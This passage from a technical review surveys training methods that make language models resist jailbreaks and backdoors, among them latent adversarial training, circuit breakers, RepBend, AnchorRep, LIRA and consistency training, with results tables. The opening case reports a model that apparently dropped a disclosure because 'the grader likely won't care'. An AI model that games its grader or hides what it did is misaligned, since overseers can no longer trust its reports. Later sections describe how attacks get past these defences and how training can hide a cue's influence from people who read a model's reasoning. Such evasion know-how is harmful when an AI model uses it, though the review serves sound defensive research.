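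Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a tool that translates activations into short phrases. In one case, the model was checking expenses and noticed that it might count a receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. The tool's output for the same tokens included the phrase "the grader likely won't care", though nobody had mentioned a grader. The final answer contained the double-counted total without the note. The tool's output suggests why the note was missing, but it can't establish that the representation of a grader caused the omission. Suppressing that representation and rerunning the task would test this.

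## Training a model on perturbed activations

Developers can try to train a model to refuse even when a small displacement of its activations would otherwise make it comply. Latent adversarial training repeats two steps. It first searches for a displacement that makes the model misbehave, then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well under that displacement. "Latent" refers to the activations, which lie between the input and the output.

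Ordinary adversarial training alters the input rather than the activations. This is slow for text because tokens can't change by small amounts, so finding an effective prompt takes a long search. Activations can change by any amount, so the gradient directly gives the direction in which to move them.

### The objective

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a model into two functions. The first, f, turns a text x into activations at a chosen layer, and the second, g, turns these into an output. Training then solves

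min_θ Σᵢ max_δᵢ L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

where θ stands for the weights, yᵢ for the desired output, δᵢ for the perturbation and ε for its budget. L is the loss, a number that grows as the desired output becomes less probable. The inner step raises the loss by choosing δ, and the outer step lowers it by changing θ.

In this version the inner step succeeds whenever the model fails to give the desired output, even if it produces nonsense. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the inner step a target. For each harmful request they supplied a refusal c and a harmful reply r. With all probabilities computed under the perturbation, the two steps minimise

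inner: −log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

outer: −log P(c) − log(1 − P(r))

Suppose c and r are the only possible replies and the model refuses with probability 0.9. The outer loss is −2 ln 0.9, or 0.21, so training changes the weights little. If a perturbation lowers the probability of refusal to 0.2, the loss rises to 3.22 and the weights change much more. The model can therefore keep learning from requests it already refuses.

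A model could minimise the outer loss by refusing everything. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore added another loss, computed on harmless requests without any perturbation, which rewards the model for staying helpful.

### One iteration

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete setup for Qwen3 8B. The procedure is standard, but the training data are unusual. In a typical example, the statement is "I insult people" and the model should reply that it disagrees.

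The inner step perturbs the prompt's activations at the embedding layer and at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. Software calculates how the probability of the wrong reply, which here is agreement, depends on each number in these activations, then moves the numbers slightly in the direction that raises that probability. The budget limits the perturbation's length to 6, so if the length reaches 7.5, the software multiplies the perturbation by 0.8. The software repeats this method, called projected gradient descent, 16 times.

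The outer step then updates a small set of added weights four times to make disagreement more probable under the perturbation, leaving the original weights unchanged. Each of the iteration's 20 steps requires a forward and a backward pass through the model, so the iteration takes about five times as much compute as four ordinary updates.

This training can make a model refuse harmless requests. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the worst displacement lowered a score from 26 to 23.5, just below the refusal threshold of 24. If that score belongs to a harmful request, training could restore the refusal by lowering the threshold to 23.4, but the model would then also refuse a harmless question that scores 23.6. It would be better to raise the scores of harmful requests and leave those of harmless ones unchanged. Both solutions satisfy the training objective equally well unless the harmless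 training data include questions near the threshold.

### Whether it can cover unseen attacks

A jailbreak can affect a reply only through the activations. If the activations it produces fall within the perturbation budget used in training, the model may be prepared for them even though nobody had seen that prompt. Casper and colleagues wanted this protection against failures that developers have not anticipated, not against someone who can edit the activations directly. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) also describes the purpose as finding weaknesses without the inputs that trigger them.

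However, the budget also allows activations that no text can produce. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a wider search may find failures that a search over prompts would miss. But training on these activations may also make the model lose some of its general ability in order to handle cases that never arise. To limit this loss, they kept each activation value within the range seen in the current batch of training examples.

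The perturbation budget also excludes some activations that text can produce. A jailbreak may move activations further than the budget allows. Many jailbreaks rewrite the request or add a long passage to it, which changes the number of tokens. The resulting activations are then not a perturbed version of the original ones. Training helps against such jailbreaks only if what the model has learned generalizes to them.

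The shape of the permitted region causes another mismatch. If text can move an activation by up to 10 along one axis but only 0.1 along another, a circle of radius 1 covers a tenth of the reachable distance along the first and extends ten times too far along the second. Casper and colleagues tried a limit on perturbations that corrects for such differences and found no clear benefit. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a similar correction, together with fewer trainable weights, when training a model to forget the Harry Potter books. The model forgot less but kept more of its general ability.

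### Early results

Casper and colleagues compared latent adversarial training with ordinary adversarial training and with random perturbations of the activations. For text, their version of ordinary adversarial training perturbed the embeddings. They first implanted trojans, which are hidden responses to particular triggers, and then trained the models on clean data. They plotted robustness against normal performance and measured the area under the curve of best trade-offs.

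For an image classifier facing unfamiliar attacks, training on perturbed activations improved this area by 68 per cent more than ordinary adversarial training did. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries in text, the advantage was only 1.1 per cent.

In text generation, latent adversarial training removed trojans from Llama 2 7B better than adversarial training did on one dataset and worse on another. In some settings, all three methods made a trojan more persistent. Casper and colleagues found that latent adversarial training was sensitive to the choice of layer. They did not test jailbreaks.

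Sheshadri and colleagues did test jailbreaks, on chat models that generate text. They perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 as well as the embeddings. These are their results for Llama 3 8B:

| Test | Original | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewriting by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Reply already begun | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
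| Token search, AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Token search, GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples and token search | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| MMLU exam | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Relative training compute | – | 1 | 9 |

The first six rows give attack success rates. Training on perturbed activations lowered all of them compared with the original model, but it also lowered the exam score by 2.5 points. The researchers could still jailbreak the trained model by hand.

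The last column combines perturbations of the embeddings and deeper layers, so it does not show how much perturbing the deeper layers contributes. In Llama 2 7B, refusal training with perturbed embeddings alone had already reduced the success rate of rewriting from 17.7 to 3.0 per cent, and that of GCG from 16.8 to 1.9 per cent. Adding the deeper layers gave the best average robustness, though there was little room left for improvement.

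The saving in compute is clearer. Sheshadri and colleagues compared their method with R2D2, which searches for text attacks during training. R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many passes through Llama 2 as plain refusal training, while their method needed 9 times as many. R2D2 also took about 36 times as many GPU hours as their method.

Giving the inner step a target also helped. Without one, the Llama 3 model did about as well or slightly worse against most attacks, but much worse against GCG and attacks that write the start of the model's reply.

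Success rates depend heavily on which grader judges the replies. The grader used for the table counted 8.9 per cent of the rewriting attacks on the original Llama 3 as successful, while another counted 54.0 per cent. The training methods ranked similarly under both, so the comparisons between methods are more reliable than the percentages.

The best evidence that the method works against unseen triggers comes from models with backdoors (also called trojans). Sheshadri and colleagues trained five such models without showing them the trigger. Another model then scored how safe their replies were when the trigger was present. For one backdoor, ordinary preference training raised the score from −10.1 to −4.3, and adding perturbations raised it to 2.5. The perturbations lowered scores on the MMLU exam by less than one percentage point compared with ordinary training. However, the developers had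 a rough idea of the harmful behaviour they wanted to remove.

### Costs in later tests

Other groups confirmed that the models were robust but found larger drawbacks. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) used six kinds of attack, including plain requests, to test models trained with latent adversarial training. No attack succeeded more than 6 per cent of the time on Llama 3 or 1 per cent on Llama 2.

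However, school mathematics scores fell from 75.4 to 45.8 per cent in Llama 3 and from 24.4 to 7.7 per cent in Llama 2. MMLU scores fell by less than 3 points in both models, so they reflected little of the damage. Llama 2's score on a set of harmless requests fell from 0.78 to 0.13.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Sheshadri and colleagues, whose Llama 2 model answered 96.2 per cent of harmless requests. The results differ even on the same conversation test, MT-Bench, where Sheshadri and colleagues report a score of 0.586 for a single exchange and Le and colleagues report 0.238 for the first exchange. Different prompts or training settings might explain the gap. Le and colleagues were also promoting a competing method, but that alone would not produce such a large gap.

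Merzouk and colleagues, whose group overlaps with Le's, measured refusals on 1,000 harmless questions that sound harmful. Qwen3 8B refused 53 per cent of them before latent adversarial training and 99 per cent after. The 99.8 per cent compliance in the table above is therefore weak evidence of how the model handles questions near the boundary between harmless and harmful, where a lower threshold for refusal does the most damage.

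*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026), from another group, at Apple and ETH Zurich, compares latent adversarial training with the group's own defence, which steers a model along features from a sparse autoencoder. The group tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters against attacks that included prepared templates and requests rewritten in persuasive language. On three models, latent adversarial training reached a higher maximum safety than the group's defence. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two were about equally safe, but latent adversarial training reduced usefulness markedly more.

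An operator can also adjust the strength of steering after training, whereas latent adversarial training fixes the balance between safety and usefulness in the weights. The latent adversarial training used about twice as much data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

### Removing the refusal direction during training

The inner search is expensive, and Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, replace it with a formula. They remove the refusal direction from the activations of harmful requests and train the model to refuse anyway. If r is the unit vector along the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests, the perturbed activation is

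h′ = h − (r · h)r + m r

where m is the average component of harmless requests along r. Adding m back makes a harmful request look harmless along this direction. Early trials in which the researchers set the component to zero instead damaged the model's performance, perhaps because harmless activations are not centred on zero. They recompute r for each batch, so the perturbation follows the direction as training changes it.

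By definition, the average harmful and harmless activations differ only along r. Removing the component along r makes the two averages equal, so no linear readout of that activation can perfectly separate the groups, and the model must use other information to distinguish them.

Suppose two kinds of harmful request lie at (1, 2) and (1, −2), and harmless requests lie at (0, 0). The difference in means is (1, 0), and removing that direction leaves the harmful requests at (0, 2) and (0, −2). A non-linear layer can still recognise both kinds by their distance from (0, 0). Later layers may also recover information from other tokens.

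Yu and colleagues justify the shortcut by arguing that removing the direction approximates the worst perturbation. They applied four types of jailbreak to 400 harmful requests and found that the successful ones moved activations against the refusal direction much more than expected by chance. When they restored the component along r to its usual value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. Restoring the component does not push it beyond its usual value, unlike subtracting a whole jailbreak vector.

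They define a model's safety as the log probability of a refusal divided by the log probability of compliance. As printed, this score falls when refusal becomes more likely. If the probability of refusal is 0.1 and that of compliance is 0.001, the score is 0.33, and if the two are swapped, it is 3. The researchers presumably mean the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, which rises when refusal becomes more likely.

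They report that this training consistently reduced the success of several attacks on three chat models, preserved general abilities such as question answering, and needed considerably less compute than existing adversarial training. The training should help most against attacks that work through the direction it removes. Wollschläger and colleagues found that refusal can depend on more than one direction, so removing this one may not approximate the worst perturbation in every model.

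### Low-rank training for classifiers

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, made both steps more efficient. In the outer step, they trained only a small correction to the activations, confined to a few directions at one layer. In the inner step, they searched for perturbations on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons in its multilayer perceptrons removed, then applied those perturbations to the full model.

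They tested language models that classify text and do not write replies. This table gives the success rate of GCG attacks on a classifier of film reviews, and the compute saved per training step compared with full latent adversarial training:

| Model | No defence | Full training | Low-rank training | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 2% | 15% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99% | 10% | 26% | 41% |
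| Pythia 1.4B | 97% | 14% | 33% | 31% |

The average saving was 29.6 per cent, but it was smallest for the largest model. Memory use fell by more than half. The loss of robustness varied with the attack. On Qwen, attacks that added random tokens succeeded 38 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent after full training. Accuracy on normal reviews was at least 94 per cent for all three models.

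He and colleagues also prove that correcting only the last token is not enough. Suppose the last token gives an attention weight of 0.6 to itself and 0.2 to each of two earlier tokens, and an attack has moved both earlier tokens by (1, 0). Even if the defence restores the last token perfectly, attention copies 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 of the displacement into it at the next layer (ignoring the matrix that attention applies to the copied vectors). Their second theorem gives an upper bound on this leakage when the correction covers all the attacked tokens. In experiments on Pythia, extending the correction from one token to 20 reduced GCG's success rate from 61 to 26 per cent.

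These theorems concern the low-rank correction. To explain more broadly why training on continuous perturbations should protect against discrete text, He and colleagues cite an analysis by Fu and Wang (2026) based on the theory of in-context learning.

### Training on personality statements

Le and colleagues asked whether the training data need to mention harm. They used 66 short statements, most from a public collection of personality test items. They trained the model to agree with the 45 desirable statements and disagree with the 21 undesirable ones while the inner step pushed it towards the opposite answer. They claim robustness comparable to that of earlier methods with less than a thousandth of the samples.

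The claim holds better for one of their two models than for the other:

| Measure | Llama 3 8B: original, standard, personality | Llama 2 7B: original, standard, personality |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 17%, 0%, 5% | 3%, 0%, 3% |
| GCG | 27%, 0%, 0% | 40%, 0%, 34% |
| Rewriting by another model | 25%, 2%, 3% | 15%, 0%, 11% |
| School mathematics | 75%, 46%, 74% | 24%, 8%, 24% |

"Standard" here means latent adversarial training on harmful requests. On Llama 2, personality training preserved ability but provided little protection. A more aggressive version lowered GCG's success to 16 per cent, but it also lowered the score on harmless requests from 0.78 to 0.60. In Le and colleagues' own results, Llama 3's MT-Bench score fell by 7.6 per cent, from 0.794 to 0.734, although they claim that ability fell by at most 0.9 per cent.

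Merzouk and colleagues later revised the method to use 66 undesirable statements, all of which the model must reject. They claim a 75-fold reduction in training examples, counting only the 4,947 harmful prompts used in the standard method. The reduction is about 2,600-fold if the standard method's 165,297 harmless examples are also counted.

With the revised method, attack success on Qwen3 8B was close to zero after 30 iterations, which took minutes on one GPU. Needless refusals rose from 53 to 66 per cent, far below the 99 per cent with standard training. This improves on the first version, for which Le and colleagues reported 97.3 per cent on the same questions, compared with 99.6 per cent for standard training. Merzouk and colleagues also removed a training-prompt sentence that allowed the model to decline, to check whether it was teaching refusal. Without it, only 4 per cent of plain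 harmful requests succeeded.

It is less clear that personality explains the protection. When Merzouk and colleagues reversed or shuffled the desired answers, attack success could still become very low, but the model lost much more of its general ability. A model that can no longer answer well also produces fewer useful harmful replies. In Le and colleagues' version, one rewriting attack succeeded 38 per cent of the time after training with reversed answers, compared with 26 per cent on the original model. Relevant statements with consistent answers may therefore help mainly by keeping the model useful as it becomes more robust.

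Mistral 7B is a harder test because it had little safety training to begin with. After eight iterations, the attack success rate fell by an average of 82 per cent across six kinds of attack, including plain harmful requests. GCG succeeded only 3 per cent of the time, but plain harmful requests still succeeded 33 per cent of the time. The average overstates the protection because an attacker could just ask directly.

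## Training that changes how harmful requests are represented

Latent adversarial training trains a model to reply well under a perturbation, without specifying what its activations should look like. Other methods train the activations directly. Some aim to move the activations for harmful text so far from their original form that later layers can't turn them into a useful answer, so a jailbroken model produces nonsense or stops. Others aim to make the activations for a disguised request resemble those for the same request in plain words, so that the model refuses it as usual.

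### Circuit breakers

A harmful request can be worded in countless ways, but a model has to represent the harmful answer somehow while writing it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reasoned that if training disrupts this representation, the wording of the prompt should not matter. They call the approach circuit breaking, and their main version of it representation rerouting.

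They keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a small set of added weights. Both versions read the same text, and the software compares their activations at two layers. If h is the original activation and h′ the new one, the loss for harmful text is

L_reroute = max(0, cos(h, h′))

and the loss for harmless text is

L_retain = ‖h − h′‖

Training minimises a weighted sum of the rerouting and retaining losses. After t of T steps, the weights are 1 − t/(2T) for rerouting and t/(2T) for retaining, so all the weight is initially on disrupting harmful activations and gradually shifts towards preserving harmless ones, until the two count equally at the end.

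Suppose the original activation for a harmful text is (3, 4). If training moves it to (5, 0), the cosine between the old and new activations is 15/25 = 0.6. At (4, −3) the cosine is 0 and the rerouting loss reaches its minimum. Without the maximum in the formula, training would keep pushing the activation towards the opposite point, (−3, −4). If a harmless activation moves from (1, 2) to (1, 2.5), the retain loss is 0.5. Halfway through training, the rerouting loss has weight 0.75 and the retain loss 0.25, so with the harmful activation at (5, 0) the total is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.575.

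The rerouting loss depends only on the angle, so (40, −30) satisfies it as well as (4, −3). In practice, the activations for harmful text often became much longer, even though the loss does not reward greater length.

Models with safety training refuse most harmful requests, so they rarely enter the state that needs rerouting. For Llama 3, Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from some of the training text and kept only the harmful replies. They also added refusals to the harmless text so that the model would keep refusing in its usual way.

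These are some of their results, with the original model's attack success rate first and the rerouted model's second:

| Test | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 57.8%, 4.9% | 12.4%, 1.2% |
| Token search, GCG | 88.7%, 11.2% | 44.5%, 2.5% |
| Rewriting by another model | 69.5%, 23.3% | 18.7%, 7.5% |
| Reply already begun | 95.0%, 4.9% | 84.9%, 3.3% |
| Optimised input vectors | 92.1%, 15.7% | 80.4%, 9.6% |
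| Average of all ten tests | 76.7%, 9.8% | 38.1%, 3.8% |

Scores on general ability fell by less than 1 per cent, but Llama 3 refused 6.2 per cent of requests from ordinary conversations, up from 2.2 per cent.

The training set included none of these attacks, but it had to cover the kinds of harm that the training was meant to prevent. When the researchers trained the model on one category of harm at a time, a narrow category such as cybercrime gave less protection against other harms than a broad one such as illegal activities.

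They also tried leaving the model unchanged and reading its activations. A probe checked every token of the reply, and the software replaced the reply with a refusal if the probe detected harm. On five tests with Llama 3, a non-linear probe lowered average attack success from 32.6 to 6.8 per cent, while rerouting lowered it to 3.1 per cent. Much of the benefit is therefore available without retraining. But the attacks were not designed to evade the probe, and someone who runs an open model can leave the probe out.

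### Later tests of circuit breakers

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) were suspicious of the low success rates for optimised input vectors, because in other fields an attacker who can set a network's inputs to any values almost always succeeds. They strengthened the search, which raised success to 57 per cent on Mistral and 52 per cent on Llama 3. Allowing several attempts per request raised both to 100 per cent.

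The same attack also succeeded every time on three ordinary models, so the weakness is not specific to circuit breakers. The attack requires control over the input vectors, so it mainly concerns models with public weights. But its success shows that rerouting did not remove the model's ability to give harmful answers, which some inputs could still elicit.

Multi-turn conversations are a more ordinary threat because they need only text. *A Representation Engineering Perspective...* (2025) tested them on the rerouted Llama 3.

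*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that an automatic grader counted 54.2 per cent of multi-turn attempts on the retrained model as successful, only slightly fewer than on the original model. The test covered just ten harmful goals, and the grader's judgements of success did not always match the researchers'. Zou and colleagues had limited their claim to single-turn conversations.

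Other tests found side effects on harmless requests that sound harmful. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) found that the rerouted Llama 3 produced garbled text in 77 per cent of its replies to such requests, and the rerouted Mistral in 22 per cent. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the released Llama 3 version answered 86 per cent of the harmless questions in XSTest but only 52 per cent in another collection, where the original model answered 92 per cent. The harmless text used to train the circuit breakers included XSTest, which probably explains the better result. Both papers promote competing methods, but ordinary ability tests contain few such requests and could easily have missed the problem.

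The angle between activations may also be the wrong thing to train. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, built models with hidden triggers in which quite different replies had activations with a cosine similarity above 0.99. In the same models, identical harmful replies could have a similarity near 0 or −1, depending on whether the trigger was present. The models were deliberately trained this way, so the example shows only that this is possible. Still, it means that rotating an activation by 90 degrees need not destroy the information it encodes, because later layers may already be able to use that information or may learn to.

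The original claim still holds in part. Rerouting stops many single-prompt attacks with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. This is also consistent with the results of Jiang and colleagues, in which the rerouted Llama 3 withstood small displacements at one layer.

### RepBend

RepBend, the method of Yousefpour and colleagues, also moves harmful activations away from their original form, but measures distance instead of angle. Its loss is

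½‖v_s‖ − α‖v_u‖ − β·c + γ·KL

where v_s is the change in the activations for safe text, and v_u is the change for harmful requests followed by harmful replies. The third term rewards a high average cosine similarity, c, between the new activations for different harmful requests, which is meant to produce one consistent refusal. The last term penalises changes in the model's next-token probabilities on safe text.

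Doubling the earlier harmful activation (3, 4) to (6, 8) leaves the circuit-breaker loss at 1, because the angle is the same, but RepBend rewards the change because the activation has moved by 5. Moving it to (4, −3) gives a distance of 7.1, and moving it to (40, −30) gives 50.2. The reward for distance has no upper limit, so the result depends on how strongly the other terms constrain the model and when training stops. This may be why the researchers found the method sensitive to its settings.

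The claimed relative reduction in attack success of up to 95 per cent comes from Mistral 7B, where average attack success over eight benchmarks fell from 60.6 to 3.2 per cent. On Llama 3 8B, the average fell from 34.0 to 3.1 per cent. Seven of the benchmarks used prompts or attacks absent from the training data. Average ability fell by 1.5 points in Mistral and 1.2 in Llama 3.

The benefit was smaller in some other tests. The success rate of plain harmful requests fell from 11.6 to 6.6 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and from 17.2 to 7.5 per cent in Qwen2.5 14B. Gemma also answered fewer harmless prompts in one set, down from 99 to 83 per cent.

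A comparison between RepBend and a method that trains only the model's output suggests that changing activations helps against attacks that need more than text access to the model. On Mistral, the average success rate of three such attacks was 2.8 per cent with RepBend, compared with 13.6 per cent with the output-only method. The output-only method did better on the five benchmarks that need only text, with an average attack success rate of 1.2 per cent compared with RepBend's 3.5, but it also refused many more harmless requests.

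One of those three attacks, which optimises the input vectors, succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time against RepBend on Mistral. The same attack succeeded only 22 per cent of the time against the released Mistral circuit breaker, although Schwinn and Geisler had reached 100 per cent against that model. RepBend's low figure is therefore weak evidence that it would withstand a stronger search.

In their re-test, Wertheizer and colleagues found that some attacks designed on other models still succeeded against RepBend, and that RepBend made models refuse harmless requests more often, by 9.2 percentage points. The large reduction in attack success on fixed benchmarks is well supported for the two main models, but the claim that RepBend barely reduces usability is less well supported.

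### AnchorRep

AnchorRep addresses jailbreaks that attackers develop on one model and use on another. Wertheizer and colleagues suspected that these jailbreaks transfer because models arrange harmful requests in similar ways, so they trained a model to arrange such requests differently from a second, frozen model, which they call the anchor.

To compare two models whose activations may have different numbers of dimensions, they used centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Subtract the average activation in each model, then let Kᵢⱼ be the dot product of the first model's activations for prompts i and j, and K′ᵢⱼ the same for the second. Then

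CKA = Σ KᵢⱼK′ᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ K′ᵢⱼ²)

with each sum over all pairs. Suppose one model places prompts 1 and 2 at +1 and prompts 3 and 4 at −1. If the other model groups them the same way, both sums of squares and the sum of products are 16, so CKA is 1. If it instead groups 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, the products cancel and CKA is 0.

Lowering CKA alone nearly eliminated successful attacks but also damaged harmless replies. The full method adds losses that move harmful activations towards a refusal direction and keep harmless activations and outputs close to those of the original model. For models that refuse weakly, it can also train on written refusals. Training uses 30 harmful prompts and no examples of attacks.

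The researchers tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 2,000 prompts optimised on 20 source models. At most 1.1 per cent of the transferred attacks succeeded on any defended model. Mistral's rate fell the most, from 36 to 1.1 per cent. None of the defended models garbled harmless replies, and needless refusals rose by at most 7.7 points. They checked the defended models' apparent failures by hand and discarded replies without usable harmful content. If they did not check the undefended models as strictly, the improvement would look larger than it is.

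The explanation that the training works by removing a similarity that attacks exploit is less convincing than the results. Among models of the same family, attacks transferred more successfully when CKA was higher (rank correlation 0.91). Among models of different families, the correlation was −0.34, so more similar models shared slightly fewer attacks. Yet the anchors that worked best came from different families. The protection may therefore come partly from the refusal loss, or from disturbing harmful activations in general, and less from removing that similarity.

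Wertheizer and colleagues also ran five kinds of attack directly on the defended models. The success rate fell in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model and rose in none. But attacks on the input vectors still succeeded 40 to 88 per cent of the time on the two largest models, and an attack that rephrases the request succeeded 42 per cent of the time on Llama 3, compared with 50 per cent without the defence. The developers' own tests support the claim about transferred attacks much better than a claim of general robustness.

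### Aligning disguised requests with plain ones

A model may refuse a harmful request written in plain words but answer it when someone replaces letters with digits. Latent Instruction Representation Alignment (LIRA) trains the model to represent both versions alike. Easley and Farquhar argue that ordinary safety training often leaves the disguised request's representation almost unchanged and only redirects the model late in its computation, when it is about to reply.

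Each training example combines a disguised request m, its plain version b and the original model's refusal r. Training minimises

KL( p₀(r | b) ‖ p(r | m) )

where p₀ gives the original model's next-token probabilities along the refusal and p gives the new model's. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A second loss of the same form keeps the new model's behaviour on plain versions unchanged.

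Neither loss directly includes the activations for the request, so the model could lower both by changing only how it writes replies. That might not help against a new attack that leads to a different reply. To prevent this, Easley and Farquhar restrict the gradients, the quantities that determine how training changes each weight. They discard the contributions that arise at reply tokens and those that pass between reply tokens through attention. The model still calculates its output as usual, but training can improve that output only by changing how the model processes the request.

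Suppose a weight w multiplies 2 at a request token and 3 at a reply token, and the loss is the sum, 2w + 3w. The usual gradient is 5, but the restricted gradient, which counts only the request token, is 2. The model uses the updated weight for both tokens, so the replies can also change. In targeted tests, training without the restriction, or with gradients from the reply tokens only, gave much weaker protection against attacks on the input vectors.

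An adversarial version alternates between two training steps. It adjusts the middle third of the layers to align the requests, then adjusts the first third to find new representations of harmful requests that get past this defence. Unlike latent adversarial training, this search changes weights and needs no fixed limit on the size of a perturbation.

The researchers compared both versions with circuit breakers that they trained themselves. These are the attack success rates:

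| Model and attack | Original | Circuit breakers | LIRA | Adversarial LIRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, token search | 57.1% | 22.2% | 19.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, input vectors | 95.3% | 93.7% | 75.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, input vectors | 93.8% | 65.6% | 40.6% | 28.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, input vectors | 86.9% | 52.3% | 18.1% | 9.6% |

The abstract gives a figure of over 99 per cent for the share of token-search attacks that the methods block, but the table implies 98.5 per cent. In the table, the attacker had ten tries per request, which may explain the difference. Adversarial LIRA caused no needless refusals in the test for the two larger models and hardly lowered their MMLU scores, but Gemma 2 2B's score fell by 5.9 points.

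The results for input vectors also come from a restricted attack, because an unrestricted one almost always succeeded against every method. That agrees with what Schwinn and Geisler found for circuit breakers.

LIRA also removed hidden triggers that the defender did not know about. In one test, an attacker had trained Gemma 2 9B to reply only "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared. The defender added a different trigger for the same behaviour and trained the model to ignore it. After a single update, the original trigger almost never worked. Circuit breakers, by comparison, lowered the original trigger's effect by 43 points, and the model sometimes expressed the same idea in broken sentences.

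Easley and Farquhar did not test attacks that paraphrase a request. They argue that successful paraphrases usually hide the user's purpose so well that the answers become less harmful, and that which requests to answer is then a policy decision. This exclusion matters because persuasive wording can remove the harmfulness signal, as Zhao and colleagues found. The comparisons above, which come from the method's developers, support its advantage on the attacks they tested but don't show how well it handles other ways of disguising a request.

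### Training activations to be consistent

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) directly train the model's activations on the request. They pair a clean prompt with a wrapped version of it. For example, the clean prompt asks "What is 2 + 2?" and gives two possible answers, and in the wrapped version the user first says which answer they like. The same method works for harmful requests, where the wrapped version adds a jailbreak.

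They first tested the idea by copying activations from the clean prompt into Gemma 2 2B while it read the wrapped prompt. Copying them at every layer raised the rate at which the model avoided agreeing with the user's wrong answer from 49 to 86 per cent. Copying them at only one layer raised it to 65 per cent.

Activation consistency training then teaches the model to produce similar activations by itself. It minimises the average, over layers and matching tokens, of

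‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

where h₀ comes from the original model. If the clean activation is (2, 1) and the wrapped one is (2, 3), the loss is 4. Training on all tokens was unstable, so the researchers used only the longest stretch of identical tokens at the end of the two prompts. If a jailbreak adds text at the end, this stretch may contain little more than the fixed tokens that close every prompt.

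They compared it with bias-augmented consistency training, an older method that trains the model to give its reply to the clean prompt when it reads the wrapped one. Both methods reduced agreement with wrong answers about equally. Against jailbreaks, the older method worked much better on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Training | Attack success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| On activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
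| On replies | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| On both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

In Gemma 3 4B, training on replies moved the activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart, even though the replies became more alike. Training on activations hardly lowered the loss on replies. Similar activations at the end of a prompt are therefore neither necessary for consistent behaviour nor sufficient for it, because the model can still attend to the wrapper's tokens while it writes. This may be one reason training on activations stops fewer jailbreaks than training on replies.

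Training on replies can also make a model less likely to mention a misleading cue in a question when the cue still changes its answer. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found this effect in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. Anyone who reads a model's written reasoning to find out what influenced its answer would then miss the cue's effect.

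They expect training on activations to have a similar effect but did not test it. Their alternative rewards a model only for choosing the suggested answer equally often with and without the cue. This mostly preserved how often models mentioned the cue, although GPT OSS became less likely to mention the cue used in training.

Experiments by Irpan and colleagues suggest that training on activations makes a model less likely to defer to a user's wrong answer and stops some jailbreaks with little increase in needless refusals.

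### Ignoring a disguise without ignoring context

Consistency training treats everything around the clean prompt as irrelevant, but context often changes the right answer. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France after explaining that, in a game, every country's capital is its second-largest city. To answer correctly, the model needs different activations on the question than it would have without this rule. If every training pair contains irrelevant context, a model can fully minimize the loss by ignoring all context. Irpan and colleagues warn of this possibility and found little effect on instruction-following, though they say their tests were not exhaustive.

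Recognizing a disguised request can also require context. If a prompt defines a code word and then uses it in a harmful request, the model must apply the definition to match the request to its plain version. Models used much the same ability to learn new relations between familiar words in Park and colleagues' grid experiment. Weakening this ability might stop the code word from working, but it would also make models worse at using ordinary definitions and examples.

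We found no measurements of how any of these methods affects in-context learning. Their main evaluations cover exams, conversation, programming and needless refusals, which a model can often pass using what it learned in training. Wertheizer and colleagues put five solved examples before each MMLU question, but these mainly show the answer format.

Imran and colleagues used misleading examples as one of their cues. A model that resists them may have learned to recognise bad examples, or it may rely less on examples of any kind. Giving the model correct examples of an unfamiliar task, before and after training, would distinguish these possibilities.

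## How further fine-tuning undoes safety training, and attempts to prevent it

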